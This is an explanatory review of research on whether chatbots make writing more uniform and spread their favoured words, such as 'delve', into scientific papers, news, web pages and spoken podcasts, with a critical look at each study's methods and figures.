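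The writers' revisions changed the essays' embeddings only slightly, and in various directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and moved the essays into a region with no human-written ones. The models also replaced more of the vocabulary. In general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the writers typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

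The researchers made this map with principal component analysis, which finds the two directions in which the embeddings vary most and ignores the rest. Essays that are far apart on the map therefore have different embeddings, but essays that overlap may still differ in the directions the map leaves out. The map also can't show whether an essay's argument changed or only its wording, because embeddings reflect both.

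The models moved the essays in a common direction even when asked only to correct grammar, but by much less. With one embedding model, GPT-5 mini's reported shift was about 0.05 for grammar corrections and 0.24 for "minimal" edits. The instruction for a "minimal" edit was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so large changes there are unsurprising. It is more worrying that, in individual examples, a model asked to correct grammar also changed the essay's claims.

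Larger tests suggest that models usually preserve most of a text's content. In *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories. The average similarity between an original and its rewrite was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and colleagues' study of 880,000 texts found that the writing became more uniform but kept the same core content. However, two essays can cover the same points and reach opposite conclusions, so a high similarity score doesn't rule out a changed conclusion.

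### How revision changes both the centre and the spread

A shift in a common direction doesn't by itself make texts more alike. If three authors average 10, 20 and 30 words per sentence and a model adds 15 words to each figure, the authors still differ as much as before. To reduce variety, the model has to change some texts more than others, for example by pulling each one part of the way towards a target:

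new value = old value + k × (target − old value)

With a target of 60 words and a k of 0.5, the three averages become 35, 40 and 45. Every text now has longer sentences, on average, than any of the originals, and the standard deviation has halved. If the target were the original average of 20, the results would be 15, 20 and 25. The standard deviation would still halve, but the overall average would not change.

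Van Nuenen's results look like a pull towards a target other than the human average. When asked to "improve" a story, all three models moved each of the 13 measures of style in the same direction. The table shows the average change for some of these measures.

| Feature | Change after revision |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Average word length | +9% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
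| Contractions | −31% |

The models also made the stories more alike. Across a larger set of 58 features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the variation between stories on 78%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 74% and GPT-5.4 on 60%. The clearest example is contractions, which became much rarer in transcripts of speech but slightly more common in written recollections that had few to begin with.

A model can give each text a more varied vocabulary while making the texts more like one another. The vocabulary of a revised story usually becomes more varied, and one standard measure of this rose by 53%, so a user who sees only one story might think the model makes writing less uniform. Agarwal and colleagues saw something similar among their Indian participants, whose texts repeated fewer words when written with suggestions.

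When van Nuenen told the models to preserve the author's voice, the average effect on style shrank by only 32%. The models stopped removing contractions, but still cut first-person pronouns almost as much as they did without that instruction.

### AI-written peer reviews

People might take more care when their reputation is at stake. The researchers who ran the money and happiness trial also looked at writing outside the laboratory, in peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a major AI conference. The conference forbade reviewers to generate reviews with AI, but a detection program classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had one review classified as AI-generated and one written by a person.

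The average score was 4.43 out of 10 in the AI-generated reviews and 4.13 in the human ones, a difference of 0.3, although the study's abstract describes it as a full point. The human reviews were 32% more likely to praise a paper's clarity and 58% more likely to criticise it. The AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work).

This part of the study is observational. Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers as an explanation, but not differences between reviewers. Reviewers who let a model write for them may have been busier or less expert, so their reviews might have differed from the others even without it.

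### What preserves variety

Editing a model's draft restores part of a person's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed wedding vows, letters of apology and other texts in which personal style mattered to the 81 people who wrote them. Each person wrote some texts alone and edited drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini for others. Their edits made the drafts more like their own writing and more varied as a group. But the edited texts were still closer to the model's style than to their authors', and more like one another than the texts people wrote alone.

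The participants didn't seem to notice, and considered the edited texts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. They may care about aspects of style that the embeddings don't capture. The comparison also underestimates how well people recovered their style, because the unaided texts were written for different tasks.

People edit more if they have a reason to stand out. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked 200 people to write short stories and 400 to write a sales pitch for a camera. Half of each group could chat freely with GPT-5 mini. The researchers also decided at random whether to pay bonuses for originality or for technical quality.

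Most people with access to the model asked it for a complete draft. These first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people eventually submitted. Among people who used the model, rewarding originality made the pitches significantly more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The reward had no significant effect on the stories, possibly because there were fewer of them. Even with the reward, people who used the model wrote less varied texts than people writing alone.

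Writers who copied little from the model wrote stories about as varied as the unaided ones. But they chose how much to copy, as with the heavy users in the earlier trial, so they might have written more distinctive stories anyway.

The effect also depends on which part of the work the model does. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to invent metaphors for experiences such as a boring class, and to explain each one. They randomly assigned each person to work alone, to see metaphors and explanations by GPT-4o first, or to invent their own metaphor before seeing suggested explanations. The table shows how much each kind of help increased similarity compared with working alone.

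| Help from the model | Metaphors only | Metaphors with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and explanations | +0.036 | +0.028 |
| Explanations only | +0.007 (not significant) | +0.046 |

People who invented their own metaphors kept nearly all their variety of ideas. The study's design almost guaranteed this, since they wrote the metaphor before the model's suggestions appeared. But it shows that writing down an idea before seeing suggestions is a practical way to protect variety of ideas, even if the wording around them becomes more uniform. Without help, people whose first language wasn't English produced more varied metaphors than native speakers. That advantage was no longer detectable when the model supplied the ideas, but it remained when the model supplied only explanations.

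More varied suggestions may help too. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeats the core of Doshi and Hauser's experiment with ideas from several AI personas instead of a single prompt. Each persona's ideas were similar to one another, but the personas differed enough to keep the whole pool varied.

In a large experiment, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) even found that seeing a model's ideas made people's own ideas more diverse as a group, without changing their average creativity. Participants listed unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing a mix of examples from a model and from other people. They had to come up with their own ideas, whereas a writer who accepts a suggested sentence puts the model's words directly into the text.

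## Has written language changed since 2022?

Words that chat models use unusually often have become much more common in scientific papers since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and somewhat more common in news and on the web. Most of the rise probably comes from people using chatbots to write or edit, though some changes in scientific prose began before ChatGPT existed. There is less evidence that people's texts have become more alike.

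### Three ways for a word to spread

Suppose "delve" appears in 1% of articles one year and in 3% two years later. Chatbots may have written some of the newer articles or polished people's drafts. People may also have picked up the word from chatbots and started using it themselves. The count would be the same in each case.

The table shows what the main research methods can detect.

| Method | Text a model wrote | Text a model edited | Words people adopted |
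|---|---|---|---|
| Counting favoured words | Yes | Yes, if the words survive | Yes, but can't tell them from the rest |
| Running an AI detector | Yes | Sometimes | Only if the whole text resembles a model's |
| Measuring how much texts differ | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can't tell them from the rest |
| Having a model rewrite old texts | No | Yes, but not how often it happens | No |

Words also go in and out of fashion for reasons unrelated to AI, so researchers need to compare any rise in a word's use with earlier trends. Adoption is the hardest of the three to isolate because a finished text rarely shows whether its author used AI, so some researchers study unscripted speech instead.

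### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) studied word use in 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 in a straight line to 2024, then compared the result with the share of abstracts that actually contained the word. Epidemiologists estimate a pandemic's death toll the same way, by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

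"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in about 14 times as many. "Potential" was already common, so its relative increase was smaller, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

The pandemic had also changed the vocabulary of these abstracts. In 2021, 190 words were unusually frequent, and nearly all of them, such as "respiratory", related to the subject matter. In 2024, 454 words were unusually frequent, and almost all of them reflected style. Two thirds of these style words were verbs, whereas a new research topic would mostly bring new nouns. This is good evidence that the writing itself had changed.

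If people's word use stayed on trend, the extra 5.2 percentage points for "potential" must come from abstracts that went through a model, so at least 5.2% of abstracts did. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a list gives a higher minimum. A list of 291 rare words gave 13.6%, and a list of ten common words, such as "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. The final figure of 13.5% is the average of the two.

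The two lists share no words, so their agreement is reassuring. But both depend on the assumption that people didn't adopt the words in their own writing. Kobak and colleagues say they can't separate adoption from direct use of a model, though they expect adoption to be much smaller and slower.

The minimum was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and about 20% for those from China and South Korea. Native speakers might use models just as often but be better at noticing and removing words that sound unnatural, which may explain some of this gap.

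### From a minimum to an estimate

To estimate the actual share of documents written with a model's help, researchers treat a collection as a mixture of two kinds of text. Write β for the share written with help, q for the share of all documents that contain a certain word, and p_human and p_model for the word's share among unaided and aided documents. Then

q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_model

which gives

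β = (q − p_human) / (p_model − p_human)

Researchers can measure q directly and predict p_human from earlier years. p_model is harder to estimate because nobody knows which documents were written with a model's help. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated it from text that they had models generate. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes their results for 1.12 million papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024. The estimated share of text modified by models rose steadily, and fastest in computer science, where it reached 22% by late 2024. It was lower in mathematics and in the Nature journals, and higher for shorter papers, crowded research areas and authors who often post preprints.

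These estimates depend heavily on p_model. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found the word "these" in 50% of biomedical abstracts from December 2025, compared with the 33% predicted from the earlier trend. If 60% of aided abstracts contain the word, β is 0.17/0.27, or 63%. If 80% do, β is 36%. Liang and colleagues got 18% and Geng and Trotta got 35% for the same set of computer science abstracts from early 2024, because the two teams generated their text with different prompts and models.

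Holzwarth and colleagues estimate β without generating any text. They set p_model to 1, its maximum, which gives the lowest possible β (25% for "these"). They then use a list of favoured words long enough that nearly every aided document should contain at least one, so the actual p_model is close to 1 and the lowest possible β is close to the true share. In a simulation, this method came within 2 percentage points of the right answer. The table shows their estimates for 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers.

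| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

A paper could count toward the 89% even if a model had edited only a few of its paragraphs. For random passages of 255 words, the December estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. Surveys make these estimates plausible. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of researchers said they used models for help with writing.

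But a long word list makes the method sensitive to changes in people's own writing. Suppose 98% of papers contain a listed word and the old trend predicts 80%. The estimated share of aided papers is then 0.18/0.20, or 90%. If people have adopted some of the words and 90% of unaided papers would now contain one, the true share is 0.08/0.10, or 80%. If 95% of unaided papers would contain one, the true share is 60%. Adoption could therefore make the estimate much too high, although it would have to be very widespread to bring the true share below half.

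The researchers also found that, before 2023, the favoured words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers than in papers from mainly English-speaking countries. By 2025 they were almost equally common in both groups. Estimated model use was 72% in the first group and 37% in the second, which is probably the main reason the difference shrank.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

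According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Geng and Trotta found that the use of several words favoured by language models fell sharply after they became known as signs of AI in early 2024, while the use of less conspicuous ones such as "significant" kept rising.

The same pattern appears in papers from CHI, a large conference on how people interact with computers. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Over the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. Papers that never mentioned language models had nearly the same rise in 2024 as those that did, so quotations from chatbots can't explain it.

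Authors may have started deleting "delve" from their drafts, or newer models may produce it less often. Graphite's comparison of recent models supports the second explanation, since GPT-6 Astra used a group of well-known tells less often than people did. Researchers don't seem to have stopped using chatbots, because Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates kept rising through 2025. The decline in "delve" suggests that few researchers had made the word a lasting part of their own vocabulary, unless they began to avoid it on purpose.

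### Changes that began before ChatGPT

The CHI study covers 14,262 papers from all 44 conferences between 1982 and 2026. CHI 2024 was the first conference whose authors could have used ChatGPT to write their papers, so the researchers compared the conferences of 2024–2026 with those of 2021–2023. The average word became 5% longer, nominalisations became 16% more common, and passives became 12% less common. Each change was larger than the change between any earlier pair of three-year periods. The changes also match the differences Reinhart and colleagues found between GPT-4o's writing and people's.

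However, the researchers estimate that the rise in long words began in 2021, and they conclude that models accelerated an existing trend. Reading-ease scores, which fall as words and sentences get longer, fit this account. The typical score fell by 0.9 to 1.8 points a year from 2020 to 2024, by 2.9 in 2025 and by 5.0 in 2026. But CHI grew from 746 papers in 2021 to 1,703 in 2026, and new authors may write differently for reasons unrelated to models. The researchers treat the 2026 figures as provisional because changes in how the publisher produced the papers may have affected the scores.

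Researchers found little sign that CHI papers had become more uniform. Part of their evidence is that vocabulary within papers became more varied, by 19% on one measure. This is weak evidence, because van Nuenen's experiment showed that a language model can make each text's vocabulary more varied while making the texts more like each other.

A better test is how often different papers share phrases. From 2009 to 2020, in samples of 25 papers from each conference, 0.37% to 0.41% of four-word phrases appeared in more than one paper. The share rose to 0.42% in 2021 and 0.45% in 2025, then fell back to 0.39% in 2026. If chatbots were making researchers repeat one another's phrases, we would expect the share to be highest in 2026.

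Traces of authors' native languages had also begun to fade earlier. Japanese, for instance, has no equivalent of "the", and Japanese authors tend to use fewer articles in English. For *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two models to guess an author's native language from the abstract of a paper on language technology. There were eight options, with American and British English counted separately, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

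| Period | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 73% | 72% |
| 2016–2022 | 65% | 63% |
| 2023–2025 | 63% | 59% |

The larger drop came before ChatGPT, around the time machine translation improved greatly. The later drop wasn't statistically significant for either model, but with only 400 abstracts per period, the test could easily miss a real fall of a few points. The native languages are also guesses based on authors' names and where they worked.

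The trend varied by language. Japanese authors became much harder to identify, while Chinese authors remained about as easy to identify. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers may rely more on Chinese models, but have no direct evidence.

They also had GPT-4o rewrite the abstracts. Qwen3's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken guesses, fell from 0.73 to 0.46 on those from 2015 or earlier. Its score on real papers from 2023–2025 was 0.62. So models can erase far more of these traces than had disappeared from published papers, presumably because many authors don't use models or have them edit only part of a text.

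### One web page in ten

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the pages through Open Pangram, a detector that scores each page from 0 (written by a person) to 1 (written by AI). They counted pages that scored at least 0.2, so a page can count even if a person wrote much of it.

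In July 2026, 10% of pages in Common Crawl showed signs of AI authorship. Many pages are older than ChatGPT, and among those with a publication date after its release, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, and these aren't a random selection. Developers train models on Common Crawl, so later models may be trained on some of this text.

The detector flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022. Hardly any of these can have been AI-written, so 1% is a reasonable estimate of its false-positive rate. If it also caught every AI-written page, the true share in July 2026 would be

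(0.10 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) = 9.1%

If the detector caught only 90% of AI-written pages, their share would be 10.1%. An error of this size hardly affects the overall result, but it matters a lot where AI text is rare. In 2026 the detector flagged about 1% of pages on .edu sites, compared with roughly 0.5% before ChatGPT, so about half of the flagged .edu pages may be false alarms. The false-positive rate could also have risen since 2022 if people have started to write more like chatbots.

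The detector is less reliable for individual pages. Pew Research Center compared it with a commercial detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. Most pages are easy to classify as human, which raises that figure. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged equally many pages, these figures imply that only about 63% of the pages flagged by one were also flagged by the other.

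Bestvater and colleagues also counted some well-known signs of AI writing. The table shows uses per 10,000 words on pages published after ChatGPT's release.

| Feature | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Favoured words, such as "delve" and "pivotal" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Since early 2023, em dashes have become about twice as common and "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as common. These figures depend on the starting point, and early 2023 is a weak one because few pages in those snapshots could have been published after November 2022. Since the second half of 2023, "it's not just X, it's Y" has risen by only about 26% and the favoured words by 21%, while em dashes have become 2.7 times as common.

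### Has writing become more uniform?

The most direct evidence comes from *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. Its three studies together use more than 880,000 texts.

The first study has two parts. In one, the researchers scored the complexity of computer science abstracts, stories on Reddit and articles from Patch, an American local news site. They calculated the variance of the scores within each month, and tested whether it fell when ChatGPT came out and whether its trend changed afterwards. They also tested whether the share of texts that a detector classified as AI-written helped predict later variance.

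| Texts | Immediate change at release | Trend afterwards | AI share predicts variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | None detected | Steeper fall than before | Yes |
| Reddit stories | None detected | Fall | Yes |
| Patch news | Sharp fall | Slight fall | No |

The immediate drop was significant only for Patch, although Sourati and colleagues describe the overall result as an immediate shock followed by a sustained effect, and Scimex's press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), repeats this. A change in what Patch published seems a more likely cause of the drop than ChatGPT, because a large share of the site's writers would have had to start using ChatGPT within weeks.

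The gradual declines are better evidence, although variance in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT. The prediction test for Reddit is less convincing than it looks because it uses the previous 20 months to predict each month, and only 83 months of data are too few to estimate so many effects well.

In the other part of the first study, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT. The researchers report that the rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%. In the main results, variance fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text. The exception was Llama 3 correcting the grammar of abstracts, which raised variance by 23%.

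Even if models make the texts they edit more alike, a whole collection can become more varied at first. Suppose sentence length has a variance of 100 across unaided texts and 50 across edited ones, and edited texts average 15 more words per sentence. If people have models edit half of the texts, the variance of the whole collection is

(100 + 50)/2 + 15²/4 = 131

The extra variance comes from the gap between the two groups. Once models edit every text, the variance falls to 50. So models may have affected a kind of writing even if its variance hasn't fallen.

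The second study tested whether rewriting hides information about the author. The researchers trained classifiers to guess people's traits from their original texts, then applied them to rewritten versions. The table shows the F1 scores and how much of their advantage over random guessing the classifiers lost.

| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
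| Age group | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 36% |

The scores fell by only about 0.07 on average, but the classifiers weren't much better than guessing to begin with. With rewritten texts, they more often wrongly labeled the writers as older, male, Democrats or less empathetic. However, the classifiers were trained only on original texts, and one trained on rewritten texts might find clues that these missed.

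The third study looked at individual clues. In the original texts, using long words was linked to openness, a personality trait. After rewriting, this link was no longer significant, possibly because models lengthen everyone's words, but the link between openness and swearing remained. A link that loses significance may have weakened only slightly, so these results are better evidence of which clues are vulnerable than of how much information is lost.

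### News in English and other languages

English-language news has changed less than scientific writing. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared about 33,000 articles from 2018 with 29,000 from 2024. Kobak and colleagues' style words rose from 0.23% to 0.35% of the words in the articles, not counting very common words like "the". Vocabulary did not become less varied, although the researchers had expected it to. Two of their three measures of variety changed by no more than expected from chance, and the third rose by 19%.

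*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* adds some evidence on grammar. It compares New York Times articles from two different years and finds little change in the variety of their grammar or vocabulary. Like the vocabulary measures in the CHI study, its measures can't show whether articles have become more like one another. A comparison of only two years also can't show when use of the favoured words began to rise.

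Students' writing may have changed more. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) examines essays from an online course. The ratio of different words to total words fell from 0.617 before ChatGPT to 0.577 at least a year after its release, and "delve" became ten times as common. But this ratio falls as texts get longer, so longer essays could explain part of the drop.

The broadest study of news is *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* by Juzek (2026). For each language, Juzek had a small version of GPT-4.1 complete up to 100,000 sentences from news articles, then identified the 20 words the model overused most compared with the original endings. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, so some of the overuse is shared across languages.

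Juzek then compared news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024. The 20 overused words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, and the average change across all 34 was +15.1%. Words that the model and people used about equally often fell by 4.5% on average. The overused words rose by 89% in Romanian, 71% in German and 26% in English, but fell by 33% in Persian and 30% in Japanese. For the 50 most overused words, the average rise was 9.9%.

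All 34 changes, including the falls, were statistically significant, but in billions of words of text even small changes can be. A bigger concern is that the collection doesn't record which outlet each sentence came from. If it included more business news in later years, for example, words like "innovative" would become more common even if no journalist wrote differently. The comparison words help to rule out general changes in the collection, but not a shift towards topics or outlets where words typical of the model were already common.

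## Have people changed the way they speak?

Some words that chat models favour became more common in unscripted English podcasts after ChatGPT's release. Most of these words are still rare in speech, and "delve", the best-known example, has since become less common again. Researchers have hardly begun to measure whether grammar or accents have changed too.

### Why unscripted speech is the better test

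Counts of written words can't show whether people have adopted the words chatbots favour, because a chatbot may have drafted the text. People can't paste a chatbot's text into a live conversation, so someone who says "delve" while thinking aloud has made the word part of their own vocabulary, wherever they first came across it.

*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 1,000 presentations from machine learning conferences and found that words such as "significant" had become more common. This is evidence that people speak differently only if the presenters weren't reading, and many presenters rehearse from a text that a chatbot may have helped to write.

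### Finding the words and the conversations

The largest study of unscripted speech is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024). They revised it in July 2026 with more data and a stricter screen for scripted speech, so 2025 news reports give older figures.

To find ChatGPT's favoured words, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo polish about 18,000 scientific abstracts. They then gave each word a score:

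score = ln [p_edited / (1 − p_edited)] − ln [p_original / (1 − p_original)]

where p is the share of abstracts that contain the word. If a word appears in 1% of the originals and 30% of the edited versions, its odds rise from 1/99 to 3/7, or about 42-fold, and its score is 3.7. "Delve" had the highest score, at over 4.

The researchers took English podcast episodes from January 2017 to April 2026 from a public catalogue, and kept those in which at least two people took turns speaking. Three people rated 399 episodes for how spontaneous they sounded, based on signs such as "um" and self-corrections. A classifier trained on these ratings was about 90% accurate on episodes it hadn't seen. Filtering the episodes with it left 824,634, totaling 737,083 hours.

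The researchers transcribed every episode with the same software, because a change in software can look like a change in speech. In YouTube's own transcripts, for example, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its transcription model. The researchers also excluded irrelevant uses of the favoured words, such as mentions of Taylor Swift when counting "swift".

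### Estimating what would have happened without ChatGPT

A word's use might have changed even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. To estimate by how much, Yakura and colleagues used a method called synthetic control. For each favoured word, they found 100 other words whose use had followed a similar path over the six years before the release. They weighted these words so that their combined use tracked that of the favoured word as closely as possible. The combined use after the release then serves as a prediction of how often people would have used the favoured word without ChatGPT.

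In a simplified example, "delve" occurs in 2% of episodes before the release, and two comparison words occur in 1% and 3%. Giving each comparison word a weight of one half reproduces the 2%. If the comparison words later rise to 1.2% and 3.2%, the prediction for "delve" is 2.2%. If "delve" actually occurs in 3.3% of episodes, that is 50% above the prediction.

For the real "delve", five words received 82% of the weight: "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars". None of them is a synonym because the researchers excluded the words closest in meaning to "delve". If people start to say "delve" instead of "explore", then "explore" becomes rarer, and using it for comparison would exaggerate the effect. The researchers also excluded words that ChatGPT uses much more or less than people do.

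The method assumes that ChatGPT didn't affect the comparison words and that they would have kept tracking "delve" without it, though there is no deep reason why a word like "Mars" should. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis for each of the 100 comparison words, as if it were the word ChatGPT favoured. None departed from its prediction as sharply as "delve" did, relative to how well the prediction had fitted before the release. This gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01.

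### How much the words rose

The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below the prediction.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sports | −7% | −38% |
| General sample | +9% | −35% |

The early rise is clearest among people who talk about science and technology in public, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. These people probably also use chatbots more than most. In the general sample, the rise was 9%, which chance could easily explain.

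The later fall is less certain, since it was statistically significant only in the general sample. It fits the decline of "delve" in research papers, and may likewise have happened because people avoid the word or because newer models use it less often. Editing one set of abstracts with GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the odds of "delve" about 380-fold, while editing them with GPT-5 lowered the odds slightly.

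Yakura and colleagues also looked at the 36 words with the highest scores in science and technology podcasts. After the release, 28 of these words trended upwards relative to the predictions and 8 trended downwards, but only 13 of the rises and 2 of the falls were clear. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their predictions.

The researchers say that use of each of these words typically peaked about 50% above the prediction. But the average change in trend was 0.030 per year on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a rise of only about 11% after 18 months (10^0.045).

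### The same podcasts before and after ChatGPT

A smaller study from Florida State University gives a better idea of how rare these words are. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. For each podcast, they used the same number of episodes from before 2022 as from after it. They looked for 34 words that had become much more common in writing, and 20 of them occurred in the podcasts. The table shows uses per million words for some of them.

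| Word | Before 2022 | After 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.5 | 3.5 | +141% |
| boast | 0.8 | 2.0 | +140% |
| delve | 2.9 | 4.3 | +47% |
| align | 18.8 | 25.6 | +37% |
| significant | 39.7 | 46.6 | +17% |
| realm | 22.3 | 18.3 | −18% |
| crucial | 19.1 | 14.4 | −25% |
| All 20 words together | 213.9 | 223.2 | +4% |

Someone who spoke 5,000 words a day at these rates would have said "delve" about once every 68 days before 2022 and once every 47 days afterwards. The difference could be due to chance, because the word occurred only about 80 times in all the transcripts.

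Fourteen of the 20 words rose in use and six fell. Of their synonyms, 42 rose and 45 fell. Anderson and colleagues report an average rise equivalent to 23% for the favoured words and 3% for the synonyms. The 23% is much higher than the 4% in the table's last row because the average gives rare words almost as much weight as common ones.

These figures also seem to come from raw counts, although the later transcripts contain about 6% more words. Adjusting for this lowers the favoured words' average rise to about 16%, which is still statistically significant. The synonyms' rise becomes a 3% fall, so the gap between the two groups remains.

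The two podcast studies agree on "boast" and "surpass" but disagree on "crucial", which rose relative to its predicted frequency in Yakura and colleagues' data but became less common in the Florida State podcasts. Florida State University's announcement of its results, *On-screen and now IRL* (2025), gives "underscore" as an example of a rising word. But the word never occurred in the Florida State transcripts, and it fell relative to its predicted frequency in Yakura and colleagues' data.

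Anderson and colleagues caution that "there is no counterfactual", so the words might have spread without language models. Podcasters may also say "align" more often because they now discuss AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Better evidence would require following individual speakers over time and recording how much AI-generated language each encounters.

### Picking up words from a short chat

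Podcasts can't show how any particular speaker learned a word, so Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people, registering their plan in advance. Each person chatted by text with a GPT-4o chatbot to guess which of six pictures it had. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word or phrase, chosen at random, from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix". After each of 12 rounds, the person described the correct picture aloud.

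On average, people used a word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17% if the chatbot had used the alternative. After working on puzzles for three minutes, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and the figures were 58% and 23%. Later, when asked to choose between the two words, people picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its choice of words.

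Random assignment makes this good evidence that a chatbot can change the words people say. But the researchers tested people only once, three minutes after the chat, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day. They call the result "entrenchment" in people's vocabulary, which is a strong conclusion to draw from such a short delay. People also described the new pictures for a future player of the same game, which gave them a reason to keep using words that had just worked.

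### Could something else explain the rise in podcasts?

Many of the favoured words were already becoming more common before 2022. A steady rise can't explain Yakura and colleagues' results, because their method compares each word with others that had followed the same trend. They also repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, all early enough to exclude data from after ChatGPT's release. The average change in trend was close to zero for the false dates and 0.033 for the real one. Chat models could still have sped up changes that were already under way, and Anderson and colleagues consider this a plausible reading of their results.

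Scripted speech is harder to rule out. Suppose 10% of the remaining episodes were scripted, "delve" was equally common in both kinds before ChatGPT, and only the scripted ones changed. "Delve" would have to become 5.4 times as common in the scripted episodes to raise its overall frequency by 44%. This is possible, since Kobak and colleagues found "delves" in 28 times as many biomedical abstracts as expected.

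An episode with an unscripted conversation can still have a scripted introduction. The classifier analyzed only about 12 minutes of audio from the middle of each episode, but the researchers counted an episode if the word appeared anywhere in its transcript. An episode would count, for example, if the host read out a promise to "delve into" the topic. The Florida State podcasts also include some scripted advertisements and questions, though Anderson and colleagues say these make up only a small part of each episode.

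Different people may also be making podcasts now. When Yakura and colleagues left out the ten shows that used "delve" most, the word's rise in science and technology podcasts hardly changed, so a few hosts can't be responsible. But this doesn't test whether newer shows attract a different kind of speaker.

Anderson and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same shows in both periods, but they matched the number of episodes, not their length. Lex Fridman's long interviews supplied about 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones, so some of the change could reflect how he and his guests talk.

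Some recent podcasts have no human speakers. According to Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones*, the Podcast Index marked 45.7% of the new shows on one day as potentially AI-made. TechRadar reports 39%, from the same source. Yakura and colleagues drew their episodes from the Podcast Index, and two AI hosts chatting might pass a test for spontaneous conversation.

This matters less for the main rise, which the researchers measured up to May 2024, than for the later fall. If newer models that avoid "delve" write many of the recent shows, the word would become rarer in the data even if people kept saying it just as often.

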